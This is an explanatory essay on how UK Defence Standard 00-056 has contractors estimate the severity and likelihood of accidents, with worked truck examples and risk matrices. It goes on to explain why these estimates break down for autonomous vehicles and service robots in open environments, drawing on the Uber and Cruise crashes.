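# Estimating the severity and likelihood of harm from autonomous systems in open environments

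## How UK Defence Standard 00-056 has risk estimated

In risk estimation, safety engineers work out the severity and likelihood of each accident a system could cause, before anyone judges whether the risk is acceptable. Severity is how bad the harm would be. Likelihood is how often the accident is expected to happen, given either as a number (per hour, mile or year) or as a verbal category such as "remote". Engineers conventionally list the accidents first and then rate them one at a time, and the defence, shipping and offshore oil industries all use some version of this method. It is harder to apply to vehicles, robots and software that act for themselves, but the difficulty is hard to see without knowing how the method works on an ordinary machine.

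UK Defence Standard 00-056, which engineers often write as 00-56, contains a full version. The current text is the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023). It sets the safety requirements that contractors must meet when they supply the Ministry with anything from a pump to an aircraft carrier.

### Who has to follow it, and why it exists

The standard binds a contractor only when the Ministry of Defence writes it into a contract, and the two sides can agree to remove or alter clauses that do not fit the job. It covers risk to life, which includes death, physical or psychological injury and damage to health. A burnt-out engine or an oil spill counts only if it could harm someone. Systems bought off the shelf or from a foreign government are not exempt. A contractor may work to a civil standard instead, such as ISO 26262 for road vehicles, but must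 then find and fill the gaps between the two standards.

The contractor supplies the risk estimates and the reasons for them. Under the guidance that makes up Part 2 of the standard, an "accountable person" on the Ministry of Defence's side keeps ultimate responsibility for risk to life, and only such a person may decide that a risk is low enough.

Drafting of 00-056 began early in 1989. Geary (1991), who worked at the Sea Systems Controllerate in Bath, explained the reasons in *Safety Management*. The Ministry was already writing a companion standard, 00-55, for safety-critical software, but had no agreed way of deciding which software was safety-critical. There was little to copy outside heavy construction, nuclear power and chemicals, so the drafters started from a large defence contractor's in-house procedures. They circulated a first draft in mid-1989 and tried it on live projects, which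 showed that its classification of systems was too simple.

The standard was, from the start, a response to engineers having too little experience of new designs. Geary argued that an engineer could look at a fairly simple mechanical system, see its mechanisms and judge how it might hurt someone, and that design rules improved after each accident. With software and faster technical change, new designs arrived before anyone could learn enough from the old ones. Engineers therefore had to identify hazards through analysis. They also had to do so early, because a correction after production, according to Geary, typically cost 100 times as much as one made during specification and design.

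The first interim issue dates from 5 April 1991. Issue 2, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, replaced it in 1996. The Ministry made a larger change with Issue 3, released in January 2005. Hamilton's *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* describes how the Ministry moved away from mandating particular processes and instead required suppliers to justify their systems with safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The current edition of Part 1 is Issue 8, dated 14 October 2023. Its main change was to replace every "should" in the requirements with "shall". Contractors still choose their own analytical techniques and have to defend the choice in the safety case.

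### Hazards, causes and accidents

The procedure starts with hazards (clause 9.1). A hazard is a state of a system that could lead to harm, such as a vehicle moving without working brakes. An accident sequence is the chain of events from a cause, through a hazard, to harm. For example, a truck's brake pipe corrodes and bursts, the truck rolls on without brakes and hits a car, and the car's driver dies.

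Ministry staff learn these terms from *An Introduction to System Safety Management in the MOD* (2018), a Ministry of Defence handbook that they call the White Book. It warns against the common mistake of rating the risk of the hazard. Severity and likelihood are properties of the accident that a hazard can lead to. Brakes that fail in an empty yard present the same hazard as brakes that fail on a hill above a school, but the expected harm is quite different. Since one hazard can have several causes and several outcomes, many of them harmless, analysts have to trace back to its causes and forward to its outcomes.

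Clause 9.1 requires the contractor to identify all hazards and the accidents they could lead to, from all credible causes, within the scope of analysis that the contract sets. Besides broken parts, the contractor must consider human error, electronic intrusion, design faults and the undesired effects of a system working as its designers intended. For new technology, the contractor must also consider failure modes that nobody has seen before.

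In practice, a team of people who know the system (designers, operators, maintainers) looks for hazards by going through it part by part with a prompting scheme, asking at each point what could go wrong and what would follow. In the White Book, the Ministry of Defence concedes that there is no guarantee of a complete analysis, and asks operators to stay alert for hazards that the analysts missed. Hazards the team misses get no risk estimate. Those it identifies go into a hazard log, a running record of every accident sequence and what the contractor has done about it. If the team later decides that a hazard is not credible, it marks the entry closed and gives its reasons, but does not delete it.

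### How likely each failure is

Clause 9.7 requires the contractor to estimate the likelihood of every failure mode that contributes to a hazard, and to look for opportunities to mitigate it. The Ministry uses "failure mode" to mean an unintended behaviour of a product, service or system that could be hazardous in its wider setting, such as a brake pipe bursting or a warning light failing to come on. The estimate may be qualitative where a number is not practicable.

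Failures are estimated separately from accidents mostly because a contractor often knows little beyond its own product. A firm that makes brake valves can work out how often a valve sticks, but it may know nothing about the truck, road and load that determine what happens next. The Ministry of Defence accepts this in a note to clause 9.7 and asks for the likelihood of the failure with the assumptions written down, so that whoever builds the whole vehicle can extend the estimate.

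The contractor must also choose a unit for likelihood and justify it. Geary raised concerns about this choice in 1991. Mission hours, projectiles fired and demands on a single missile all give different figures, and without a common unit nobody can compare industries directly. The White Book gives historical figures of one death in 43 million passenger journeys by rail and one in 125 million by air. The gap would be wider per kilometre, since a flight usually covers more distance than a train journey.

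A failure rate per hour suits parts that wear out. Geary doubted that such rates apply to systematic failures, which recur whenever the same inputs or conditions recur. All software failures are systematic. A program does not wear out, and how often it fails depends on how often it receives inputs that it mishandles.

The Ministry also accepts System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), provided that the contractor still meets the intent of the standard's clauses. In STPA, analysts look for unsafe control actions instead of starting from component failures.

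### Severity and likelihood of the accident

Clause 9.8 covers risk estimation. The contractor must systematically determine the severity and likelihood of each accident, using the earlier analysis, and must express the result as risk to life. After choosing ways to reduce the risk, the contractor works out how much remains. The contractor records the assumptions, data, judgements and calculations in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct the estimate.

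Where it is not practical to quantify severity or likelihood, clause 9.8.2 has the contractor use, with the Ministry's agreement, "justified qualitative estimates for reasonable worse [sic] case risk assessment". The contractor may not omit the estimate, but may give a word such as "remote" instead of a rate, after explaining why that word is right and assuming a reasonably bad version of the accident.

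In the Ministry of Defence's *Risk Estimation* (2021), a working procedure for project teams, qualitative methods are close to the default, although clause 9.8.2 read alone suggests that quantitative methods are the norm. A team may use a quantitative method if it has accurate, suitable and complete data and the risks are high or uncertain, and it will use one if it plans a cost-benefit analysis. Otherwise it uses a qualitative method. The procedure rules out unrealistic worst cases because exaggerating a risk diverts money and attention from real ones.

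The Ministry of Defence's guidance leaflet *Safety Risk Matrices* lists historical data, detailed modelling and expert judgement as the usual sources of risk estimates. An engineer who estimates a new truck's brake failure rate from the army's current trucks is using those trucks as a reference class, the set of past cases that supplies the frequency for a new one. The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the new truck resembles the current ones.

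Modelling usually uses fault trees and event trees. A fault tree works backwards from a hazard to the combinations of failures that would produce it. Suppose a truck has two brake circuits, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on a given journey. If the failures are independent, both circuits fail on one journey in a million. If a single batch of bad fluid can disable both, that calculation is invalid, and much of a fault tree's value is in exposing such shared causes. An event tree works forwards from the hazard through the branches of what might happen next. Each path is a scenario, meaning a described course of events that a system may meet. The analyst multiplies the probabilities along the path.

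Expert judgement fills the remaining gaps, which tend to be numerous. The Ministry of Defence lets project teams use it cautiously and under the scrutiny of other experts. For complex accident sequences or very rare catastrophes, the White Book rules out relying on opinion or historical records alone. The Ministry considers deriving realistic probabilities the greatest challenge in risk estimation.

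### A worked example

In this illustrative example, a crewed army truck drives for 2,000 hours a year, and its brakes fail once in 100,000 hours. One failure in ten ends in a collision, and one such collision in twenty kills somebody.

- 0.00001 failures per hour × 2,000 hours a year = 0.02 brake failures a year
- 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002 collisions a year
- 0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001 fatal accidents a year

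That is one fatal accident in 10,000 years of driving by a single truck, which is too rare to measure by observation. Even a fleet of 100 such trucks would have only one fatal accident of this kind in a century. But the same fleet would have two brake failures a year, so after some years engineers could use workshop records to check whether the estimated brake failure rate was about right. Dividing an accident sequence into steps is useful because engineers can check the common early steps against experience, then calculate the rate of the rare final event by multiplication.

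The failure rate describes the brakes, while the 0.1 depends on nearly everything else, including gradients, traffic and whether the driver changes down, pulls the handbrake or steers for a hedge. The 0.1 might come from accident reports, an event tree or the judgement of experienced drivers, and it is likely to be the least certain number in the chain.

The result is also a rate per truck, which by itself does not give the risk to any one person. The analyst also needs the exposure, meaning how many people could be harmed and for how much of the time. If 1,000 people share the truck's risk equally, and each fatal accident kills one of them, each person has a 1 in 10 million chance of being killed in a year. If one householder opposite the depot gate bears all the risk, that person's chance is 1 in 10,000 a year.

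### Judging the estimates

Clause 9.9 has the contractor evaluate the risk against criteria that it has agreed with the Ministry beforehand. The commonest tool on the Ministry's equipment projects is a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk class to each pair of severity and likelihood categories. A matrix produces no estimates. Somebody has to bring them to it. The Ministry of Defence's example, whose grid goes back to Issue 2 of the standard, assigns these classes:

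| Severity | Incredible | Improbable | Remote | Occasional | Probable | Frequent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | D | D | D | C | C | B |
| Marginal | D | D | C | C | B | A |
| Critical | D | C | C | B | A | A |
| Catastrophic | C | C | B | A | A | A |

"Catastrophic" means multiple deaths, and "critical" means a single death or several severe injuries. The likelihood terms cover the combined operational life of every copy of the system. "Remote" means an accident is likely to happen some times in that life, and "improbable" means it is unlikely but may exceptionally happen. Class A risks are intolerable unless there are exceptional reasons for the activity. Class B risks are undesirable, and acceptable only when reducing them is impracticable. The project's safety committee must endorse class C risks, while normal project reviews are enough for class D.

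A fleet of 100 such trucks with a service life of 25 years would accumulate 2,500 truck-years and an expected 0.25 fatal accidents. One death is "critical" and 0.25 accidents over the life of the fleet fits "improbable", so the risk is class C. If the brakes fail ten times as often as the engineers thought, the expected number rises to 2.5. An analyst could call that "remote", which keeps the risk in class C, or "occasional", which moves it to class B. The Ministry asks for this sort of sensitivity analysis when the data are doubtful, and argues that the bands are wide enough for most estimates to fall in the right one.

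On a matrix with numerical axes, each band typically spans a factor of ten, so the risk within a single cell can vary by a factor of 100. The Ministry of Defence acknowledges this and other weaknesses. Analysts assess accidents one at a time on a matrix, so it does not show their total risk. If an analyst divides the truck's collision into ten accidents by type of road, each is on average a tenth as likely, and some may drop a class although the trucks are as dangerous as before. Experts who know the matrix while they are estimating may unintentionally choose the category that attracts less scrutiny from management. The Ministry uses the classes to rank risks and direct effort, and does not treat them as measurements.

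The matrix doesn't determine how much more a contractor should spend on safety. In British practice, the test is whether a risk is "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), meaning that reducing it further would cost grossly more than the reduction is worth. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sets the upper limit for a risk imposed on a member of the public at a 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, and treats anything under 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between the two may be tolerable, but only if it is ALARP. A risk above the upper limit must be reduced whatever the cost. The householder opposite the depot gate is at the upper limit, and the 1,000 people who share the risk are each well below the lower threshold.

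The argument can also be made as a cost-benefit calculation, again with made-up prices. Suppose each fatal accident kills one person, and preventing a death is valued at £2 million. A device that halves the rate of brake failure saves an expected 0.125 lives over the life of the fleet, worth £250,000. At £1,000 a truck, the device costs £100,000 in total, and the Ministry should clearly fit it. At £50,000 a truck, it costs £5 million, twenty times the benefit, and there is a fair case that the cost is grossly disproportionate. Between these prices, the law gives safety more weight than cost, and increasingly so as the risk rises.

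Such calculations are rare in practice. Usually the argument is that the design follows recognised good practice, or that competent people have weighed the options and can give their reasons. Only a court can settle whether the argument was right, and it would do so after an accident.

### Where autonomous systems come in

Issue 8 has no separate procedure for autonomous systems. The Ministry of Defence discusses them in notes meant to help readers meet the requirements. In one note to clause 7.2, on technical interfaces, the Ministry warns that systems built for "highly uncertain environments", autonomous ones among them, may send the equipment they connect to data that are themselves uncertain. A system that uses artificial intelligence, for instance, might send probabilities where the receiving equipment would once have received a definite reading. The Ministry therefore puts more weight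 on the command summary, a digest of the safety case for the officer who will use the equipment.

Clause 9.10 requires the contractor to show that the system meets its safety requirements and to be capable of detecting evidence that it does not. According to a note to this clause, autonomous systems "might inherently display unexpected behaviour due to their design". The contractor has to analyse any such behaviour that is observed and decide whether it is part of the design or a sign that the system is unsafe. A note to clause 5.7 gives autonomous systems as an example of products whose design changes quickly, and advises the contractor and the Ministry to agree how their acquisition lifecycles and deliverables will fit together. None of these notes changes clauses 9.1 to 9.9, so the supplier of a driverless truck must still give the Ministry a list of hazards and the severity and likelihood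 of each accident, just as the supplier of a crewed truck must.

An open environment is an operating environment, such as a public road, where nobody can list every relevant situation in advance. The term is more exact than "highly uncertain". The operational domain is the set of conditions in which a system's designers intend it to operate by itself, for instance on dry roads, in daylight, below 30 miles an hour. A domain can have sharp limits like these and still contain an open environment.

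## An autonomous supply vehicle: where the estimates fail

Suppose the army replaces the driver of the truck in the brake example with software. The truck still carries supplies for 2,000 hours a year, on dry roads, in daylight and below 30 miles an hour, but its route now runs through a village with a school, a weekly market and no pavements. The supplier's obligations to the Ministry of Defence stay the same.

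Part of the old analysis still applies. Brake pipes corrode at the same rate whoever is driving, and the fault tree for the two brake circuits is as accurate as before. Nobody sits in the cab, so there is one fewer potential victim. The method can still work for automated systems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) points out that autonomous railways such as London's Docklands Light Railway have good safety records. Barriers keep people off the track and signals control the trains, so engineers could describe beforehand most of what a train would meet. The village has no barriers, and the software also takes over the many small decisions that a human driver makes without anyone having specified them.

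### Risk as a sum over situations

It is easier to see which estimates fail if the truck's total risk is written as a sum over all the situations it could be in:

**total risk = sum over situations of (frequency × chance of an accident × severity)**

Frequency is the number of times a year the situation arises, or the number of hours a year the truck spends in it. If frequency is in hours, the chance of an accident is per hour. Severity here is the average number of deaths per accident.

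The brake failure of the earlier example is one term in this sum: 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.0001 deaths a year.

For a crewed truck, the contractor's sum is fairly short, covering brakes, steering, fire, shifting loads and so on. It hardly accounts for a child running into the road, because avoiding children is the driver's job. When software drives, the supplier's product must avoid the child, so the sum needs a separate term for that hazard. It also needs terms for a market, a funeral procession and a farmer who waves the truck past his tractor.

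### Situations that nobody listed

Nobody can finish that list. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) set out a method for building safety cases for autonomous systems in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*. They accept that there are too many possible scenarios on an urban street to specify them all. A scenario that falls within the operational domain but is missing from the list is neither assessed nor mitigated, and it adds zero to the sum.

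More detail doesn't solve this problem. If the analysts describe the village by ten features (light, parked vehicles, people, animals and so on) and allow each feature four values, they have just over a million combinations, without counting movement. If they use fewer features, they miss differences that matter. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an office robot whose designers list "doors" as part of its surroundings without recording what the doors are made of. Some sensors, such as laser rangefinders, cannot detect a translucent door. Similarly, an entry for "people" is too coarse for a shuttle bus that needs to treat children differently from adults.

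Even a single entry in the hazard log may have no clear boundary. *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi and Hawkins, 2025) describes "pedestrian" as a concept that nobody can fully specify. Developers instead train a pedestrian detector on labelled pictures, and what it classifies as a pedestrian depends on how it generalises from them. The supplier can therefore log "pedestrian in the road" without knowing whether the entry covers a man carrying a door.

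In the University of York's *Bounding the open context* (2020), Simon Burton, a safety engineer at Bosch, distinguished things in the environment that cannot be predicted from familiar things that nobody realises could affect the vehicle. For example, everyone in the village may know the life-size cardboard policeman outside the shop, but none of them would think to report it as a hazard until the truck braked for it and the van behind failed to brake. The environment also changes, so a list of hazards that was accurate in May could be out of date by harvest.

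Burton proposes starting with a restricted operational domain and widening it as experience accumulates. That shortens the list, but he warns that restrictions bring their own risks. For example, a truck that may drive only in good light has to measure the light continuously and do something safe if a storm darkens the sky while it is halfway through the market.

The analysts can also list a situation but misjudge its risk because nothing has malfunctioned. In a note to clause 9.7, the Ministry of Defence warns that a normal function can become hazardous when a product moves to a new environment. The truck normally stops for obstacles, which is nearly always the safe choice on a training area. But if it stops across the school gate, the children have to walk round it into the traffic.

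### Frequencies without a reference class

The engineer who estimated the brake failure rate could look at the army's current trucks, but it is hard to say which past cases to use for the situations that now matter.

The army's accident records include occasions when a child ran into the road and a driver hit or nearly hit her, but very few when a driver saw a ball roll into the road, slowed down, and drove on without incident. The analyst needs the second kind too, because the software will encounter all of them. Civilian delivery vans have driven through the village more often than any army truck, but have recorded no more of these events. Driverless taxis record everything, but mostly in cities, where the streets have pavements and no livestock. Each of these reference classes gives a different frequency, and the analyst has no principled way to choose among them.

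The problem is worse for a military vehicle because it moves between environments. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), safety consultants at the firm Adelard, wrote model safety arguments for the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's research arm. They note that hazards may vary considerably from one deployment to another, and suggest reviewing the hazard analysis before the system enters a new environment. The review can add new situations to the list, but it cannot supply a record of how often they occur in a village where the truck has never been.

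The frequencies also depend on how the truck itself behaves. People who share a road predict one another. Alexander, Herbert and Kelly argue in *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System* that an autonomous system must therefore be predictable to the people around it as well as safe in its own movements. The Highway Code requires everyone to keep left, even though driving on either side of an empty road harms nobody, because other drivers have to know where to expect a vehicle. On this view, a machine can be so clever and flexible that it is unsafe, because people can't predict what it will do.

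Prediction alone is not enough, because people act on what they predict. If the truck always stops for anyone who steps out, villagers will learn this within weeks. Children may step out to make it stop, and drivers may pull out in front of it. If people step out three times as often and the truck avoids them as well as before, the risk from this situation triples with no change to the hardware or software. Adelard's consultants ask analysts to consider how other people will behave when they know a system is autonomous. Before the truck arrives, an analyst can only guess how they will behave, and observations from the first month may not hold for the sixth.

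### Errors of perception and decision

Even if the analyst had the list and the frequencies, they would still need the chance of an accident in each situation, which for the brakes came partly from the wear of parts. Geary objected to hourly failure rates for software because a program fails whenever the inputs it mishandles recur. The objection is stronger for a camera system that has learned from examples, since nobody can list the inputs it mishandles.

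An estimate of the chance of a collision can be far too low if it treats the camera's misses as independent. If the truck's camera misses a pedestrian in one picture out of 100, and the truck hits her only after ten misses in a row, independent misses would lead to a collision once in 10²⁰ encounters. But a system that misses a woman because she is carrying a sheet of plywood will probably miss her in the next picture too. If the misses always come together, the chance of ten in a row is 1 in 100, the same as the chance of one. Multiplying the failure rates of two brake circuits that share a batch of bad fluid is the same mistake, though an engineer can find that shared cause by inspecting the fluid.

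Some of the inconsistency is already in the human labels before training begins. Shahbeigi and Hawkins cite an experiment in which people labelled the same web pages twice, four weeks apart, and on average agreed with their own earlier labels only 81% of the time. The figure may be much better for pedestrians in street scenes, but any detector trained on human labels will learn some of the labellers' inconsistency, and its developers will find this hard to detect.

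The camera's error rate also doesn't give the likelihood of harm, because some errors are more dangerous than others. Bloomfield and colleagues say that engineers who have specified acceptable failures per operating hour may need to convert those figures into performance measures for machine learning and decide which errors count as dangerous. Mistaking a goat for a dog may not matter, but mistaking a crouching child for a bin could be fatal. The danger also depends on the situation. Missing a speed limit sign, for example, matters less on an empty highway than on a busy one. The analyst therefore needs an error rate for each situation, and so again depends on the unfinished list.

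The truck can make a wrong decision even when no component has failed, a kind of error that brakes don't have. McDermid and colleagues recommend a separate analysis of decisions that would be undesirable even if the system's picture of the world were perfect. For example, the truck might see every person at the market correctly, edge forward because its training led it to predict that they would all move aside, and be wrong about one of them.

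A fatal accident in Tempe, Arizona, combined several of these problems. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road away from any crossing. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was ample time to stop. The software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it discarded the record of her movement each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross the road away from a crossing.

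Unlisted situations can be common. People cross roads in the wrong place every day, and anyone could have named this as a hazard, but the design of the software in the Tempe crash did not account for it. The Board named Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks as a contributing factor.

Shahbeigi and Hawkins treat the crash as a notable example of failure through poor safety requirements, which are one part of the explanation. The Board found that the probable cause was the inattention of the person Uber had put behind the wheel to supervise the car, who had been looking at a phone.

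### What happens after the first mistake

In the brake example, only one failure in ten ended in a collision, partly because the truck had a driver. If half of all brake failures end in a collision when nobody is at the wheel, the expected number of fatal accidents rises from 0.0001 to 0.0005 a year, even though the brakes fail no more often. The figure of one half is invented, but the supplier of a driverless truck has to estimate this proportion and cannot get it from the army's accident records, which all describe trucks with drivers.

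In a 2009 conference paper from research sponsored by the Ministry of Defence, Alexander and colleagues argued that this loss was larger than it looked. Following a procedure takes interpretation and judgement, though many engineers model operators as people who follow procedures more or less well. Some researchers hold that complex systems stay safe only because people improvise when procedures don't cover a situation. Fault trees don't include this improvisation. If software replaces the driver and performs all of the driver's listed functions, the improvisation is still lost, and the analyst cannot say how much it contributed to safety.

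Keeping a person on standby reduces risk less than one might hope. The same York paper, published nine years before the Tempe crash, compared supervisors of autonomous vehicles to control-room staff at nuclear and chemical plants, who have little to do for long periods and then must intervene suddenly, without the practice that continuous control gives. A supervisor may still be worth having, but the supplier has to justify its estimate of how reliably that person will act, and can't use the figure for drivers who steer continuously. Bloomfield and colleagues add that remote monitoring may not be effective in every situation.

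Severity, the last factor in the calculation, also depends on what the vehicle does after a collision. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7 miles an hour, according to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended the company's permits three weeks later. Cruise said in a recall notice to the federal road safety regulator that the software was programmed to pull over after a side impact and had mistaken the collision for one.

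Clearing the lane is sensible after most minor collisions, because a stationary car in a traffic lane can cause another crash. An analyst who rated that behaviour across all collisions might well have found that it reduced risk. But with a person under the car, it made the injury worse after the collision had ended. For a crewed truck, an analyst can usually treat severity as fixed by speed, mass and luck, because nearly every driver who knows that someone is under the wheels stays put. For a driverless truck, the event tree needs further branches after the impact, and the probability of each branch depends on whether the software correctly identifies what the truck has hit.

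Cruise also estimated that, before it changed the software, this kind of response could have recurred with a risk of serious injury once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. It could make the estimate because it knew from the accident what to look for, and even then the range spans a factor of ten, the width of a whole band on a typical risk matrix.

Harm can also come after the vehicle has stopped for good. If the truck gets stuck in a ford, someone has to fetch it. Alexander and colleagues mention a British officer killed in Afghanistan while trying to retrieve a crashed drone, and observe that analysts often ignore this part of a vehicle's life.

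### How much the unlisted situations could add

The missing terms could be large enough to matter, as an illustrative calculation shows. Suppose, generously, that the supplier has reduced the risk from all listed situations to 0.0001 fatal accidents a year, the figure for the crewed truck's brakes alone. Of the truck's 2,000 hours a year, 20 fall in situations that nobody listed. The chance of a fatal accident in those hours is unknown, but the analysts are willing to put it between 0.00001 and 0.01 per hour.

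- 20 hours × 0.00001 per hour = 0.0002 fatal accidents a year
- 20 hours × 0.01 per hour = 0.2 fatal accidents a year

The unlisted 1% of the truck's hours therefore adds between 2 and 2,000 times the risk of the other 99%. If each accident kills one person and 1,000 villagers share the risk equally, each villager's chance of being killed in a year is between about 1 in 3 million and 1 in 5,000, counting listed and unlisted situations together. The Health and Safety Executive would treat the lower figure as broadly acceptable and the higher as intolerable. For a fleet of 100 trucks over 25 years, the unlisted situations alone would cause between 0.5 and 500 fatal accidents, a range that runs from class C to class A on the Ministry's matrix and that more work on the brakes would not narrow.

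A supplier could fairly object that the range is biased toward high risk. The estimate for the listed situations is one fatal accident in about 20 million hours, so even the lower figure in the range makes an unlisted hour about 200 times as dangerous as a listed one. If unlisted hours were only as dangerous as listed ones, they would add about 1% to the total, which the supplier could ignore. Most surprises on a road are harmless. For example, if a hot-air balloon passes overhead or a man walks by in a bear costume, a truck that has never encountered either drives on.

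However, the listed hours are so safe because the designers could prepare for each listed situation by writing rules, collecting examples and running tests. They did none of this for the unlisted situations, where safety depends on the software generalising well from what it has learned. It may do so nearly always, but the analysts have no evidence either way, so the range has to be wide.

Observation can close part of the gap. Engineers can have a person drive the route, then go through the recordings and count how often something appears that isn't on the list. That gives a rough check on the 20 hours, but not on the chance of an accident within them. Operating the fleet would test that chance. One hundred trucks spend 2,000 hours a year in unlisted situations, so at the upper rate they would have about 20 fatal accidents in the first year. The army would soon know that something was badly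 wrong, but only after villagers had been killed. At the lower rate they would have one in 50 years, so an estimate near the bottom of the range could stay wrong by a factor of ten for the whole life of the fleet.

### What York and Adelard made of the British standards

Researchers at the University of York were studying these problems soon after the Ministry moved from prescribed processes to safety cases. In August 2007 Alexander, Martin Hall-May and Tim Kelly presented a conference paper, *Certification of Autonomous Systems under UK Military Safety Standards*. Earlier that summer they had finished a related study with John McDermid on aircraft whose control software adapts in flight, for instance to compensate for a damaged wing.

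Alexander, Hall-May and colleagues (2007) separated the program that runs a neural network from the rules the network has learned in *Safety Cases for Advanced Control Software*. A developer can build the program to the strictest level of the civil aviation software standard, and prove that it was built correctly, without knowing what the aircraft will do. A safety case that relied on the program's quality would satisfy the standard but mislead its reader. Alexander and colleagues also assumed that classical safety analysis, including probabilistic methods, would not apply to every part of such an aircraft's operation.

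They did not conclude that the British standards were unusable. They had concentrated on them partly because these standards let contractors make unconventional safety arguments. They sketched two such arguments, one that the adaptive system was at least as safe as a conventional one, and the other that its risk was as low as reasonably practicable. They called both tentative because there was not yet a safety case for an adaptive flight control system to learn from.

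The freedom to argue differently is valuable, but both arguments still need the missing terms when the vehicle is a truck in a village. To show that the truck is at least as safe as a crewed one, the supplier needs to know how safe the crewed one is in the same situations, and the York researchers themselves expected considerable difficulty in characterising human behaviour. To show that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable, the supplier must compare the cost of each improvement with the risk it removes. An expensive sensor is almost never worth fitting at an average of 0.0001 fatal accidents a year, but almost always is at 0.2.

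Bloomfield and colleagues, consultants at Adelard, examined the criteria against which the Ministry judges an estimate. Defence projects typically rate harm to the public differently from harm to people involved in the activity, such as operators. When a vehicle has no direct operator, the boundary between these groups becomes unclear. A shopkeeper who unloads the truck twice a week might count as involved, and so might a mechanic called out to it once. Whether an injury is tolerable may depend on how the injured person is classified, so they recommend that the supplier define the boundary explicitly and agree it with the people accountable for the risk.

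They also expect that the tolerable level of risk may be lower for an autonomous system, because of public perception or because the first deployments are small. Yet a novel system may temporarily increase risk in return for a later benefit, and the criteria have to either allow or forbid that trade. So even with a perfect estimate of the truck's risk, an analyst might not know whether it was tolerable.

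Designers can also misapply the criteria by overestimating the margin they gain from removing the crew. With no crew to kill, a vehicle causes fewer deaths, which leaves a margin against a fixed limit. Designers can use that margin for cheaper parts or looser supervision and still match a crewed vehicle. Alexander and colleagues thought that many people had poor intuitions about this and tried to use the same margin repeatedly. They added that a drone's margin may be small over populated areas. The same holds for the truck, because most of the people it could kill are outside the cab.

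### Would worst-case estimates do?

A defender of the standard could reply that clause 9.8.2 already allows justified qualitative estimates of a reasonable worst case where numbers are impractical. The supplier would need only a severity and a verbal estimate of likelihood, not the exact frequency of funeral processions. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest a similar approach. Where the likelihood of a machine learning failure is hard to quantify, they say, analysts may assume the worst case if necessary, and the army may gain experience through a limited first deployment.

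The reply can be tested on a few of the village's situations, using the Ministry's own example matrix.

| Situation | Reasonable worst case | Severity | Class if "improbable" | Class if "probable" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child runs out from behind a van | One death | Critical | C | A |
| Truck stops suddenly and a motorcyclist hits it | One death | Critical | C | A |
| Funeral procession fills the road | Several deaths | Catastrophic | C | A |
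| Truck misjudges the edge of the market | Several deaths | Catastrophic | C | A |

A truck weighing several tonnes can kill someone in nearly any situation that involves a person, so nearly every situation falls in the top two severity classes. The risk class then depends almost entirely on the likelihood the analyst assigns. All four situations are class C if the analyst calls them improbable and class A if the analyst calls them probable. The two severity rows differ by one class in the "remote" and "occasional" columns, but that helps only if the analyst can tell remote from occasional. The analyst resorted to the worst case for severity because they didn't know the likelihood. Assuming the worst for likelihood as well puts all four situations in class A, along with the fifty others on the list.

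The word "reasonable" and the Ministry's instruction to avoid unrealistic worst cases give some protection. An experienced analyst could justify saying that children run into the road more often than funerals pass, without knowing the rate of either. Ranking familiar situations this way is useful, but it doesn't show where unlisted situations belong, and the project's safety committee can't use it to judge whether the highest-ranked situations are intolerable or minor.

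Worst-case estimates are more useful for comparing designs than for comparing situations. If the truck drives through the village at walking pace, a collision with a person is much less likely to be fatal, whatever led up to it. A 20-kilogram delivery robot on the same street belongs in a lower severity class. A speed limit also reduces the harm in many of the situations that nobody listed, and the supplier can justify it without knowing how often any of them occurs. However, it slows delivery and creates new situations to assess, such as an impatient driver overtaking the truck outside the school.

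## Service robots: surveying the environment for unlisted hazards

The truck's supplier can't list every situation the truck might meet, but it can search more systematically for the ones it has missed. Engineers at Bristol Robotics Laboratory designed Environmental Survey Hazard Analysis (ESHA) for this purpose and tried it mainly on robots that work indoors among people, such as waiters and care-home guides. These robots are lighter and slower than a truck, and a care home is easier to survey than a village, so the method is more likely to succeed there than on a road.

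### Why a list of tasks was not enough

ISO 13482, an international safety standard for personal care robots, includes a list of common hazards. In *Environmental Hazard Analysis*, Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues (2014), whose laboratory was helping to write the standard, describe trying to find more hazards for the list by applying an established method to a design for a robot waiter.

They first broke the waiter's job into tasks: wait for a customer, take the order, fetch the drink from the bar, deliver it, and ask whether everything is satisfactory. In six sessions between April and June 2011, they applied guidewords, which are standard prompts for imagining failures, to part of this model. They used six guidewords from the University of York: omission, commission, early, late, coarse (an obviously wrong value) and subtle (a wrong but plausible value). For the task "pick up drink",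 "omission" could mean that the arm doesn't move, which harms nobody, or that the gripper holds the cup too loosely and spills the drink on the bar.

The sessions produced usable safety requirements, but the team's discussion kept moving from the robot's failures to the contents of the room. If the robot crosses the café too fast, the harm depends on what it hits. It might only knock over a chair, or it might badly hurt a child. None of the six guidewords led the team to think of a child, because they all applied to the robot's own functions. The analysis covered only the surroundings named in the tasks, such as customers, tables and cups.

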